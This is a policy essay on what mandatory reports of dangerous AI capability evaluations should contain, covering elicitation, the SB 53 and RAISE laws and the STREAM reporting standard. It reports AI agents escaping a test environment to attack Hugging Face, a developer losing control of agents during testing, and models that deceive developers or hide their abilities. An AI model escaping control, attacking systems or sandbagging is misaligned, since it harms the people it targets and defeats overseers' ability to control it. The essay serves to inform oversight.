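# Designing mandatory reports on dangerous AI capabilities so that regulators learn from them

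## What a capability evaluation report is, and when it tells a regulator anything

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and describe the results in a model report, also called a "model card" or "system card". They began doing this voluntarily, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require, or soon will require, developers to report on their testing. Legislators and regulators therefore have to decide what a report must contain for a government to learn anything from it.

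Other industries faced this problem long ago. Factories have reported their pollution for decades, and listed companies have reported their financial risks, so researchers have had time to study which reports people learned from. Applying their findings to AI requires some knowledge of how capability tests work.

### From threat to verdict

Evaluators cannot have people build a weapon to find out whether a model helps them, so they test the model on related tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) divides the procedure into four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and hold back the release or take another precaution if it succeeds.

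Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September of that year, describes two chemical and biological threats among others. In the first, CB-1, the model significantly helps someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. In the second, CB-2, a well-funded team develops a new weapon by using the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. Each description also serves as a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards or other action must follow. Other companies set different thresholds. OpenAI, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls a capability "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and "Critical" if it brings a meaningful risk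 of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

One of the proxies for CB-2 tests whether a model can predict the properties of RNA sequences and design new ones. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the sequences, each paired with a laboratory measurement, but the test-taker isn't told what was measured. The model has to predict the measurements for further sequences, then design new ones that would score as high as possible. The task itself is harmless, but anyone who wanted to enhance a pathogen or invent a toxin would probably have to design sequences too. Dyno never published the data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers.

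Anthropic calls success on this puzzle a "necessary but insufficient" sign of the ability to design novel biological sequences. Whether it is necessary matters because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a poor score on a proxy test is reassuring only if a model that fails the test must also fail at the dangerous task.

The next element is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. The model had eight attempts at the RNA puzzle, each with two hours for running tools, a graphics processor and an allowance of one million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Choices like these can affect the result more than anything else. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow flaws, a common kind of memory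 bug, in a security benchmark. A different team then, without retraining the model, gave it better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

Safeguards can hide ability in a similar way, because a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that does not know. A careful report therefore gives separate results for the model without its safeguards (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation). For the biology tests where refusals lowered scores, Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that had not been trained to refuse.

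A score means little without a human score to compare it with. Dyno graded the RNA attempts on prediction (how well the predicted ranking matched the true one) and design (how well the best new sequence worked). Since 2018, it had given the same test to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Anthropic set two marks, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on design. On prediction, it passed the 90th percentile, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human score.

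Anthropic nonetheless concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2. High scores on the proxy are necessary but not sufficient for CB-2, so they removed a strong reason to rule it out but didn't show that the model had reached it. Anthropic relied instead on experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They found that it rarely had original ideas, went along with whatever framing they gave it, and offered dose and yield figures that turned out to be guesses.

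*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of this reasoning, agrees with the verdict but notes that it relied on possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model on chemical weapons. The review also says it is unclear whether the RNA score shows the limit of the model's ability or only the limit of its budget. It estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, and it asks Anthropic to publish how the score changes with more computing power or justify the amount the model had.

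The RNA puzzle is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks scored by a fixed method. A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with ordinary tools such as internet search, often in a randomised trial. In red-teaming, people (here, specialists in biological and chemical defence) try to get harmful help from the model and assess its answers.

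### The report and its readers

A model report collects many such tests. The one for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and also covers coding skill, political bias and the model's apparent welfare. Model reports now come out so often that *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside analyst's review of that report, focuses on what changed since the last few reports.

Besides analysts of this kind, the readers include academic researchers, government testing institutes, rival developers and, increasingly, officials with legal powers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, argues that governments and other outsiders need this evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. It also criticizes many reports for omitting basic details of method, and notes that developers usually write them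 on tight commercial schedules.

An official reading a capability evaluation report is in a weaker position than the reader of an ordinary scientific paper. The official often can't rerun the tests, because they may use private questions, private software or a version of the model that never left the company, and so mostly has to rely on what the developer chose to write down.

### What makes a report informative

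A report is informative to a regulator if different facts would have produced a different report, and if that difference could change what the regulator does.

Boilerplate fails the first condition. "We evaluated the model and identified no concerns" is boilerplate if the company would have printed the same sentence after any plausible set of results. Hedged prose can pass, even without numbers. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its finding on CB-2 for Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". A reader can learn from that phrase because the company had not felt obliged to write it before.

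The second condition comes from medicine. Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020) write in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence what happens to the patient. Tuberculous meningitis kills nearly everyone who goes untreated, and the quick tests for it miss many cases, so a doctor who strongly suspects it should often treat the patient regardless of the test results.

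A regulator can face the same kind of decision as the doctor. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, and will act, say by demanding stronger safeguards, whenever that chance is above 10%. Before reading the developer's report, it therefore plans to act. The developer then reports that the model does not have the capability.

If the "no" is boilerplate, the chance is still 20%.

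Suppose instead that the "no" comes from a real test, one that detects the capability half the time when it is present and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. Of a thousand models like this one, 200 have the capability, and the test misses 100 of them. It clears 760 of the 800 that don't have it. In total it clears 860 models, and 100 of those have the capability. A "no" lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 11.6%, but the regulator still acts.

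A better test with the same false alarm rate detects the capability 90% of the time. It misses only 20 of the 200 dangerous models, so about 2.6% of clean results (20 of 780) are wrong, which is low enough for the regulator to take no further action.

| What the regulator reads | Chance of the capability afterwards | Does it act? |
|---|---|---|
| "No concern", as boilerplate | 20% | Yes |
| "No", from a test that detects the capability half the time | 11.6% | Yes |
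| "No", from a test that detects it 90% of the time | 2.6% | No |
| "No", from one of those two tests, each equally likely | 7.3% | No |

In the last row, the regulator does not know how hard the developer tried, so it cannot tell the two real tests apart when they produce the same sentence in a report. If it thinks the tests are equally likely, its estimate is 7.3% and it never acts, even when a full account of a weak test would have left the estimate at 11.6% and led it to act. If it suspects that more than about four in five developers use the weak test, it always acts, and a developer who paid for the strong test gains nothing by it. The regulator has some reason to suspect this, since a bad result can hurt the developer.

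Medical tests can have the same problem. Boyles and colleagues cite a study in which the standard microscope test for tuberculous meningitis caught 12% to 47% of cases, depending on the site, because the result varies greatly with who examines the sample. A doctor who receives a negative result would therefore want to know which laboratory it came from.

A developer can measure how often a test detects a capability by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have it, a method Kaur (2026) describes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the resulting detection rate, without which a clean result "cannot be weighed at all". The false alarm rate is harder to measure and matters just as much. If a test detects the capability 90% of the time when it is present but also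 flags 85% of harmless models, a negative result lowers the regulator's estimate of the probability that a model has the capability only from 20% to about 14%.

Even a result that looks precise can be weak evidence. Suppose a report states that a model gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark. Kaur calculates how far this result should move a reader who is deciding between a dangerous model and one that misbehaves half as often. If the dangerous model would give a harmful answer once in a hundred prompts, the result should lower a regulator's probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to under 2%. If it would do so once in a thousand, the same reported result should lower that probability only to about 16%.

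The chance that tests detect a dangerous model also depends on how dangerous it is. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats danger as a scale and assumes that test sensitivity, the rate at which tests detect a model that has reached a given level, can vary along it. If the sensitivity is a constant *r*, and the model is a distance *d* above the threshold, the chance that every test misses the crossing is e^(−*rd*). Tests are therefore most likely to miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold. Under this formula, tests that catch a given model half the time would catch a model about 3.3 times as far above the threshold 90% of the time. A single detection rate in a report, measured on a highly capable reference model, would overstate how well the tests detect models closer to the threshold.

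The 10% threshold is also a choice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) takes the standard formula from medical work of the 1970s. The formula sets the threshold for acting at 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and *H* is the harm of treating someone who is not. A threshold of 10% means that *B* is nine times *H*. A regulator who thought that missing a dangerous model was a hundred times worse than delaying a harmless one would act above roughly 1%, so it would still act at the 2.6% probability that remains after the strong test.

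The effect of a result also depends on the regulator's starting estimate. With the line at 10%, a "no" from the weak test changes the decision only if the regulator begins between 10% and about 17%. For the strong test, the range is 10% to about 51%. A regulator that begins at 5% has no plans to act, so only a "yes" could change its decision. A "yes" from the weak test is enough, since it raises the estimate from 5% to about 34%. A crude test can therefore be worth reporting to a regulator that is not yet worried, even though it is nearly worthless for reassuring a worried one.

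Probably no current test catches a dangerous capability 90% of the time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that, in general, tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. A regulator can still ask for a test's detection rate, and a developer who does not know it can say so.

People still disagree about what a law should require. Some would leave developers to write their own public reports. Others would have the law prescribe what a report must contain, have independent bodies check it, or have it sent confidentially to a government body. A fifth group thinks evaluation results are too weak a basis for a reporting duty. They disagree on four questions: whether a fixed format produces information or filler, how accurate self-reported numbers are and how audits change them, what changes when results are public rather than confidential,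 and whether a duty to report makes companies test less.

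## The case for letting developers write their own public reports

The lightest kind of reporting duty requires a developer to publish what it found but lets it choose the format. California adopted this approach in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Defenders of the approach think nobody yet knows enough to design a good standard form, and they can hold this view without especially trusting AI companies. They expect a company to reveal more by writing its own account, knowing that the state can sue if the account is false, than by filling in a form that officials designed too early.

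### Why leave the form open?

Capability tests quickly become outdated. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gave OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of modern frontier models. Twelve months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it judged able to carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. If legislators had written a list of required tests into the bill, they would have designed it for models like o3. John Bailey makes a similar argument in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

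Developers also know the most about their own models. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and asked a working group to propose a more evidence-based approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. In a passage that the Assembly committee quotes, they write that AI labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". They compare this with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking causes lung cancer and hid it. The developers' expertise is therefore a reason both to let them design the tests and to make them share the results.

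Before SB 53, disclosure was voluntary, and a frank company could suffer for it. The committee observed that model cards differed so much in depth that readers might wrongly conclude that some models were safer than others. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic warned that without a legal duty, labs could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". It also welcomed the bill's reliance on disclosure rather than the technical mandates in SB 1047. Anthropic had an interest in this, because it already published long system cards and the new duty would burden it less than it would a more secretive rival.

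Developers can promise to publish more than most legislators would have thought to ask for. In passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI pledged to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations for each category of risk it tracks and its reasons for releasing a model. The pledge was part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. If a large developer puts such a pledge in the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking the pledge breaks the law, so the state gets a detailed rule without having to write it.

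Another argument concerns timing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench bad rules, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use to write the next law. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had already presented it as a model for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Singer and Cuéllar, who both worked on the guide, are assessing their own idea, because they also worked on the California Report. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, and another of the guide's writers now works at the state office that receives developers' confidential reports.

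### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

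The smaller companies have to report little, and none of it concerns dangerous capabilities. With each new model, they must publish its release date, a way to contact the company, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use.

A large developer must first publish a frontier AI framework, its policy for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and then comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, among them the developer's capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the way it reviews test results before a release. Before or at the release of each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises:

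- its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- any other steps it took to follow the framework.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

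The developer may put all of this in its system card. It decides which tests to run, how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities and how much to write about each. A single paragraph could plausibly cover all four items on the list. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

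Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. During that time, an investigator should be able to compare the original with the public version. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

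The false-statement rule prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements are exempt only if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely believed a false claim can still break the rule if a careful company would have known the claim was wrong.

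This rule makes it risky for a developer to print "no concern" after a test that found the capability. That is a real gain, because it deters the most dishonest form of boilerplate. But it doesn't help the regulator in the earlier example tell a weak test from a strong one. A developer that runs a weak test can truthfully report a clean result in the same words as a developer that ran a much better one. The rule covers the quality of the testing only if the developer makes claims about it.

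The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Even for the smallest company in the "large" group, the maximum is no more than 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### New York's version

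New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the California committee's comparison of the two bills, New York's gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, against 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Unlike California's bill, it did not require a transparency report for each deployed model.

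Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline. They also created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* described California's law as having "already been replicated in New York", which is a fair description of the public reports.

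### How the audit disappeared

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from the California Report, and an earlier draft of SB 53 required more verification than the final version. SB 1047 would have made developers hire a third-party auditor to assess their compliance. The earlier draft of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them in early September 2025, days before the final votes. The Assembly committee recorded that the audit provision had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, and that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

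The audit was one of several things to go:

| Provision | Earlier draft of SB 53 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned, unless reasonable and in good faith |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
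| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The last row matters because outside red-teamers and auditors often work as contractors, whom this law does not protect if they speak up. They are also the people best placed to notice when a published summary makes the test results look better than they were.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still complained that a company could pay $1 million for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also thought developers should be able to leave out confidential material without justifying each redaction. All that remains of the audit requirement is that a developer must describe how it approaches the use of third parties and how far they were involved in each assessment, and it could lawfully report that they were not involved at all.

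### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation under it came within six weeks. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which was the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, pointed out that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework a "High" rating called for safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

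OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". This is a problem for the idea that the law turns promises into rules, because the company that wrote the promise is also the first to interpret it and has an incentive to write the next one more loosely. The good-faith exception wouldn't settle such a case, since it covers statements about compliance and not compliance itself. A court would have to decide what the framework required.

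The second dispute is about missing results. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and assigning it one of three tiers for each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The system cards had no sections matching the four categories.

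OpenAI had published results, but under its older Preparedness Framework, where it rated Astra "Critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. That framework has no category for loss of control. The company told Nolan and Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices line up with regulatory requirements. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told the reporters, but he said a company has to follow the rules it sets. Neither allegation is known to have led to a penalty under SB 53. If a court found against OpenAI over the tiers and treated each release as one violation, the company would owe at most $3 million.

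Supporters of open-ended reporting can fairly claim this episode as a success. Within days of Astra's release, the Midas Project, a small nonprofit with no access to OpenAI's models or staff, was able to compare two public documents and find that one lacked what OpenAI had promised in the other. But if OpenAI had reported a "tier 1" for loss of control, the Midas Project could not have found out whether the tests behind that rating were any good.

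In July, between those two disputes, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, over about two and a half days. The reporting system missed the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state concluded the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. Under the statute, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This was another result of the late amendments, which limited several categories of incident to those that do actual harm. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had opposed.

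California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its monitoring and its secure test environments, and alleges that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's first page cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53, although the allegations sound very much like violations of SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 offers only a fine, and Bonta also wants a court to order changes. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

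The public disputes of the first year are mostly about one company, so they can't show how well developers in general complied. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project says it has seen a consistent pattern across the industry, in which companies tend not to keep commitments that interfere with a release. The Midas Project is a campaigning organisation that looks for violations, but nobody in government has published a count to compare with its own.

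### Who checks?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had predicted much of this. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), ARI objected that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. This fits what happened in 2026, when the two main allegations about published frameworks came from a nonprofit and reached the public through a magazine.

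ARI also complained that the law gives the government no emergency powers and sets no standard for what companies promise. A company could lawfully announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't think the risk is important. It could also, ARI wrote, drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new policy. The law is a little stronger than ARI suggests on this last point, because a developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It therefore can't lawfully drop a promise without telling the public, but it can give whatever justification it likes.

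ARI could also cite the California Report to criticize the law that came out of it. The working group had written that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in public documents, though it concedes that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. Developers' published frameworks form a written record that regulators can use against them if their claims later turn out to be incomplete or false. Employees who work on these risks can also take their concerns to the Attorney General, and the law bars developers from retaliating.

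This argument is persuasive about outright lies but much less so about weak tests, because a written record becomes useful only when something else reveals the facts. Nothing may ever reveal that a developer could have elicited more from a model and didn't try. Even after a public disaster, the facts can emerge slowly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The complaint also says OpenAI had recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

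Others reply that mandatory audits would be premature. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, which opposes the audits in Illinois's SB 315, argues that without a trusted framework for evaluation, auditors would produce inconsistent and even meaningless results. The RNA puzzle gives this argument some support. But if experts can't agree on what a good test looks like, the public can't judge a developer's own summary very well either. And even without a settled science of evaluation, an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, or assigned its model a tier as promised.

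The two camps are closer than they sound. ARI called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" and objected mainly to making it the national standard, because Congress might take years to fix it. Singer and colleagues also call it a first step, and say that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation and better reporting of serious incidents. By August 2026, ARI (2026) was proposing a federal law under which developers would still write their own frameworks, but would have to meet minimum standards and submit to independent assurance. California may require independent checks sooner. In *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, published in October, Johnson (2026) reported renewed interest there in mandatory audits, which legislators had cut from the bill thirteen months earlier.

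## The case for prescribing what a report must contain

An auditor can check a result only if the developer has reported one. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, its public account of testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was a single sentence, which said that Meta had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off.

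Some people therefore want the law to list questions that every report must answer. They argue that without such a list, readers can't interpret a result or compare it with anyone else's. Even simple tests can give different scores when different organisations run them. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Cards* that three organisations had published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on MATH-500, a fixed set of mathematics problems, and that the scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The organisations probably used different settings. A reader who doesn't know the settings can't tell how much of the gap between two models' scores comes from the models themselves.

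A required list also makes omissions visible. A developer writing in its own format might leave out how human experts did on a test because it never measured this, thought it unimportant, or disliked the result. Most readers won't notice the gap unless the law requires either a human score or a reason for not having one.

Defenders of open-ended reporting worry that officials would design a form too early. This is a good objection to a law that names particular tests, which go out of date within months. It is weaker against a law that prescribes questions, because questions stay useful for longer. For example, "How many attempts did the model get?" was worth asking about o3 and is still worth asking about GPT-6 Astra.

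### What STREAM requires

STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, is probably the most detailed list of questions that a report on dangerous capability tests should answer. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025. They started from common gaps in existing reports and revised their draft with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the complete version. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report good enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns the full point on every applicable criterion.

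They also tried to make the criteria hard to satisfy with boilerplate. They preferred narrow questions, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, because a developer can answer a broad one like "How did you develop the test?" without giving any useful information.

The standard first requires the developer to say who the attacker is, what the attacker wants to make and which of the model's abilities would help, so that a reader can judge how relevant the test is to the threat. The developer must also say which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether it chose them before running the test. In a hypothetical example, McCaslin and colleagues treat a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, as strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert, and a higher score as only weak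 evidence that it can. A developer that has committed to such a threshold can't quietly change it after seeing the result. The developer must also include a sample question and answer and say whether they are typical, because an example conveys the difficulty of a test better than a description.

Nine criteria cover how the developer built and marked the test, though no single test has to meet all nine, since three apply only to human markers and three only to automated ones. Readers need the number of questions to judge how far luck could have moved the score, and the answer format because a model can guess at multiple choice. The developer must also say who wrote the answer key and who checked it, since errors in the key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If people marked the answers, the developer must report their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from a model,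 and how often they agreed. If another model did the marking, the developer must say which one, what instructions it had, and whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's. Some automated markers have favoured answers from their own model family. A marker can also be too strict, and one that rejects a correct answer for using different units makes the model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

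The three criteria on elicitation most directly help a regulator who cannot tell a weak test from a strong one. The developer has to identify the version of the model it tested, the safeguards that were active and any attempts to get round them. It must also describe the prompts, tools, scaffolding and limits on time and computing. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives an example of how much these details can matter. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from its model Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR, an independent evaluator, had previously got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, so the difference between the two testers' scores for that model was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

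STREAM requires developers to summarize scores suitably, usually with the average and the best result, and to give the number of runs and a margin of error. The best result matters because an attacker may need only one dangerous answer. According to the same forum post, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Developers must also report what happened when they varied the conditions, for example by taking away a tool or allowing more computing time, or say that they didn't try. If the score was still rising when the allotted computing time ran out, the test hasn't measured the most the model can do. The outside reviewer of Mythos 5.1 raised this question about the RNA puzzle.

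A developer that compares its model with people must report how many took part, how it recruited them, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Bored or hurried experts score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human comparison must explain why and offer another reference point, such as evidence that a more capable model already on the market scores higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn, however, that if every developer compares its model with the previous one, models can gradually pass a dangerous level without any single comparison looking alarming.

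The last five criteria concern the conclusion. The developer states its verdict and how much each test contributed to it, what results would have changed that verdict, and whether it registered those results in advance with someone credible. It predicts how the model's abilities will change over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, or over one to two years if anyone will be able to download it. It also says how long its safety team had with the results before release, and whether anybody disagreed. A regulator can act on all of this. For example, a safety team that had only two days may have missed something, and a forecast that the next model will reach a dangerous level of capability gives officials time to prepare.

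Some of these details could help an attacker, so the developer may black out part of a sample question as long as readers can still see how hard it is. It may also withhold a detail if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and prints that body's attestation. McCaslin and colleagues suggest this for elicitation methods that are too sensitive to describe. The public then learns that someone outside the company has seen the methods and thinks they were thorough. The attestation's value depends on who signed it and exactly what they vouched for.

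### The same entry, written twice

Both entries below are invented, as are the model, Heron 2, and all the numbers. They describe the same test of the same model.

**Invented entry, as boilerplate**

> We take biological risks extremely seriously. We assessed Heron 2 with a rigorous suite of evaluations, including challenging virology benchmarks, and consulted leading experts. Although the model showed improved scientific knowledge, we found no evidence that it would give meaningful help to malicious actors. We will continue to monitor this area closely.

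**Invented entry, as an informative report**

> This test concerns a science graduate who wants to make a known virus and would probably fail at the laboratory work. It has 120 questions about experiments that went wrong. The model must pick every correct explanation from a list and gets no credit for a partial answer. Two virologists wrote the answer key and two others checked it. The annex has a typical question, with the name of the virus removed. We tested the release version of Heron 2 with its safeguards removed. It had web search and 20 minutes per question, and it refused none. Over ten runs it averaged 41% (95% confidence interval 38% to 44%), and its best run scored 47%. Without web search it averaged 33%. With safeguards on, it refused 104 of the 120. Fifteen virologists with doctorates, who had the same tools and time and earned a bonus for high scores, averaged 36% (30% to 42%).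 Before testing, we told the UK AI Security Institute that a score under 20% would rule the capability out, and that we would treat it as present if the model beat the experts' average on both this test and our protocol-writing test. Heron 2 beat the experts on this test but not on protocol writing (52% against 61%). We therefore cannot rule the capability out, and we will release the model only with safeguards on. One of our six reviewers wanted to treat the capability as present. The team had nine days with the results. We expect our next model, due in about five months, to beat the experts on both tests.

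The boilerplate is consistent with everything in the longer entry, and with almost any other result short of a disaster. From the longer entry, a regulator learns that the model does about as well as experts at one relevant task (the ranges overlap, so its lead could be chance) and that safety depends heavily on the safeguards. It also learns that it has roughly five months to prepare for a model that will probably do better. It can ask the institute whether the developer named those marks in advance. The longer entry is under 300 words. McCaslin and colleagues likewise found, when they wrote their own sample answers, that a few sentences are enough for many criteria.

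STREAM has no criterion for the test's detection rate, which Kaur considers essential. The regulator could estimate the rate from the account of elicitation, but adding a 29th criterion would be better.

### How the reports of spring 2025 did

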